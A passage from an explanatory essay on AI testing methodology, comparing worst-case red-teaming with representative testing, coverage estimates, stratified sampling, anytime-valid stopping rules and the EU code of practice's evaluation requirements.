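The result for worst-case testing depends heavily on the 1% chance of finding B. If that chance were 0.01%, 1,000 worst-case tests would leave an expected loss of 0.0100, hardly better than the 0.0104 from representative tests. If the testers were searching in the wrong place, the loss would be 0.011, the same as with no testing. Nobody knows *d* for an undiscovered fault. Planting known failures, as Gupta and colleagues did, gives an estimate, but only for failures that resemble the planted ones.

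Frankl and colleagues assume that a given input always passes or always fails, but a language model can pass on one run and fail on another with the same input. For a language model, *d* is therefore the chance of choosing a dangerous input multiplied by its elicitation probability.

The model also assumes that testers notice every failure and repair it completely without causing new ones. This is optimistic even for ordinary software. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced had been introduced during attempts to fix other failures. Finding a severe failure is much less useful if the developer can't repair it properly. If the repair in the example removed only half of B's failures, the expected loss after worst-case testing would be about 0.006 instead of 0.0009.

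Cost matters too. For a single rare fault, Frankl and colleagues show that worst-case testing is better when

*d* × number of worst-case tests the budget buys > *q* × number of representative tests it buys

If a worst-case test took ten times the resources of a representative one, the budget in the example would cover only 100 worst-case tests. The expected loss after those 100 tests would be 0.0047, still less than half the loss after 1,000 representative tests.

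Which method works better can depend on how many tests are run. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with 20 faults. One affects one input in 1,000, and fault-hunters are good at finding it. The other 19 each affect one input in 10,000, and fault-hunters nearly always miss them. After 400 tests, fault-hunting leaves a slightly lower failure rate than representative testing (0.00226 against 0.00250). The rates are equal at about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, representative testing has cut the rate to 0.0007, while fault-hunting leaves it at 0.0019.

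Another of their examples shows how judging a red team by the number of failures it finds can mislead. A program has one fault that affects 1% of inputs and five that each affect 0.1%, and the testers can run six tests. The fault-hunters aim one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each of the rarer ones and a 1% chance of finding the common one. They have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for representative testers. But they have only a 4% chance of getting the failure rate down to 1% or lower, compared with 6% for representative testers. Getting there requires finding either the common fault or all five rarer ones, and each of the representative testers' six tests has a 1% chance of finding the common one.

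A developer can't know *q* and *d* in advance, so the exact split in the first example can't be applied directly, but it seems wise to run some tests of each kind. Representative tests will find common faults even when the testers' theories about the system are wrong, and worst-case tests are the only realistic way to find a fault like B. Frankl and colleagues also mention preliminary results suggesting that fault-hunting is less predictable than representative testing. Even when it does better on average, it may more often leave a program with an unacceptably high failure rate.

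### Coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant possibilities that a set of tests includes. In ordinary software, testers can count the statements in a program and check how many have run. Nobody can list everything people might say to a chatbot, so testers have to define categories themselves. They usually need to cover situations (what the system is being used for), users (who is using it and in what state) and behaviours (what might go wrong).

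The number of prompts in a test doesn't show how many situations, groups of users or behaviours it covers. A customer-service agent with 20 common situations, ten groups of users and ten behaviours to check has 2,000 combinations to test. If a tester has a model reword one angry refund request 50,000 times, the prompts cover only one situation and perhaps one group of users. A set of 2,000 prompts, one for each combination, could cover them all.

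Even one test for each of the 2,000 combinations would be thin coverage. If the agent fails in 5% of conversations in one combination, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 59 tests in that combination, or 118,000 tests for all 2,000. Few teams would pay for that many, so it makes sense to run more tests where a failure would be severe.

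The share of situations that tests cover can differ greatly from the share of traffic they cover. If ten situations out of 100 accounted for 90% of conversations, testing only those ten would cover most of what users do now but little of what the system might face.

A random sample of conversations gives a rough idea of how much traffic the categories miss. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, approximates the share of traffic in situations the sample missed by dividing the number of situations that appear exactly once by the sample size. If people sort 10,000 conversations by situation and 40 situations appear exactly once, about 0.4% of traffic is in situations they haven't seen. The estimate applies only to current traffic, and it can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

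#### When a search finds nothing

If a random sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. A worst-case search that finds no failures gives no such limit, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find an existing failure.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a severe fault, and a 50% chance that the search is looking in the right place. If it is, the search is certain to find any fault. If it isn't, it will find nothing. After a search without failures, the probability of a fault falls only to

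(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 33%

Running the same search a million more times wouldn't lower this figure, because the remaining doubt is about whether the testers are looking in the right places. A team with different ideas about where to look might lower it.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Stratified sampling combines some of the advantages of both kinds of test. The developer divides real conversations into groups by apparent risk, samples the risky group much more heavily than its share of traffic, and then corrects for this:

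failure rate = sum over the groups of (group's share of traffic × failure rate in the group's sample)

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The system fails in 2% of those and in one in 100,000 of the rest, so it fails in about 0.021% of all conversations. A simple random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 21 failures, and the estimated failure rate would typically be off by about 22%.

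If the developer instead takes 50,000 conversations from each group, the risky half will contain about 1,000 failures and the ordinary half probably one or none. About 1% of the combined sample fails, nearly 50 times the true rate, so publishing that figure uncorrected would be badly misleading. After the correction, the typical error is about 7%. A simple random sample would need about 900,000 conversations to be as precise. The developer also gets about 1,000 real failures to study, instead of the 21 expected from a simple random sample of 100,000.

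Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary group. Each failure there counts 99 times as much as one in the risky group, so a few failures that the classifier wrongly marked as ordinary can noticeably change the estimate. This is a good reason to sample ordinary conversations as well as risky ones. A developer who ignored the ordinary group could not discover that the classifier was missing an entire kind of failure.

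Reweighting also requires knowing how common each group is, which rules out invented scenarios like the blackmail test.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers often choose each test based on earlier results and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid under these conditions. A tester who checks for a significant result after every test and is willing to continue indefinitely will eventually get one, even when nothing is wrong.

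*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a stopping rule that remains valid however the tester chooses the tests. The tester first defines what counts as a failing group, for example any group that makes up at least 5% of inputs and in which fewer than 85% of answers are correct. The tester then starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that a chosen group is failing.

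In a simple version, the tester bets that the true figure is 60%. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67. If the system really gives 85% correct answers, the average multiplier is

0.85 × (0.60/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.40/0.15) = 1

so the tester can't expect to make money. When no group is failing, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop as soon as it does and report a failing group, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four wrong answers in a row are enough. If the group's true figure is 60%, the stake grows by about 20% per test and typically reaches 20 after 16 or so.

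To pass a system, the tester places a separate bet, which grows when the system's answers are good. The tester can't start this bet until after a set number of tests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully start it earlier, because a tester who is still learning might be about to find a failing group. Even after the wait, a pass means only that this tester, with this budget, isn't managing to find a failing group. It approaches a guarantee that none exists only if the tester's strategy is certain to find one eventually.

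One experiment simulated a system that was weak at chemistry and tested it with science questions. Sampling plans fixed in advance often missed the weakness, so the system passed. A tester who already knew where to look could detect it in 15 to 25 questions. When the system had no weakness, better testers needed more questions to pass it, so a quick pass may just mean the tester was poor.

They also tested a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The standard was 83%, so the system would have passed a test of its average agreement. The adaptive tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

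This kind of rule is useful for expensive tests that need an expert's judgement, but it has two limits for rare failures. It gives a verdict but can't estimate a failure rate, because the tester deliberately chooses difficult cases. The experiments also covered only failing groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, while fault B affects one message in a million. A developer could set stricter standards, but passing them would take many more tests. If the standard were one failure in 1,000 and the tester bet on one in 10,000, the stake would reach 20 only after about 3,300 tests in a row without a failure, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

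### What the EU Code asks for

European rules leave much of the division to developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, applies to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only about five to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but the code offers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying rules starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

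Signatories have to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", but a word is hard to check against later events.

Many of the testing requirements concern worst-case tests. Signatories must:

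- include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour
- work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers could
- test their safeguards under attack
- use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find suitable evaluators

The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. That helps prevent a rushed search, but time alone doesn't ensure good coverage.

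Other requirements concern real use. Signatories have to test the model with tools and software that match those people are expected to use with it, and monitor it after release. The European Commission's examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, incident reports and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. Because these are only examples, a company could rely on feedback and incident reports alone, which don't give a failure rate.

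Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will help officials see what a test was like and notice absurd scenarios, but they are far too few to check a low failure rate. If the model failed in 1% of runs, five samples would have a 95% chance of including no failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need to do so to check how often rare failures occur.

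The chapter doesn't set a ratio of worst-case to representative tests. A fixed ratio would probably be a mistake, since the best division depends on the risk and on what the developer already knows. But a company that ran only worst-case tests would struggle to justify its probability estimates.
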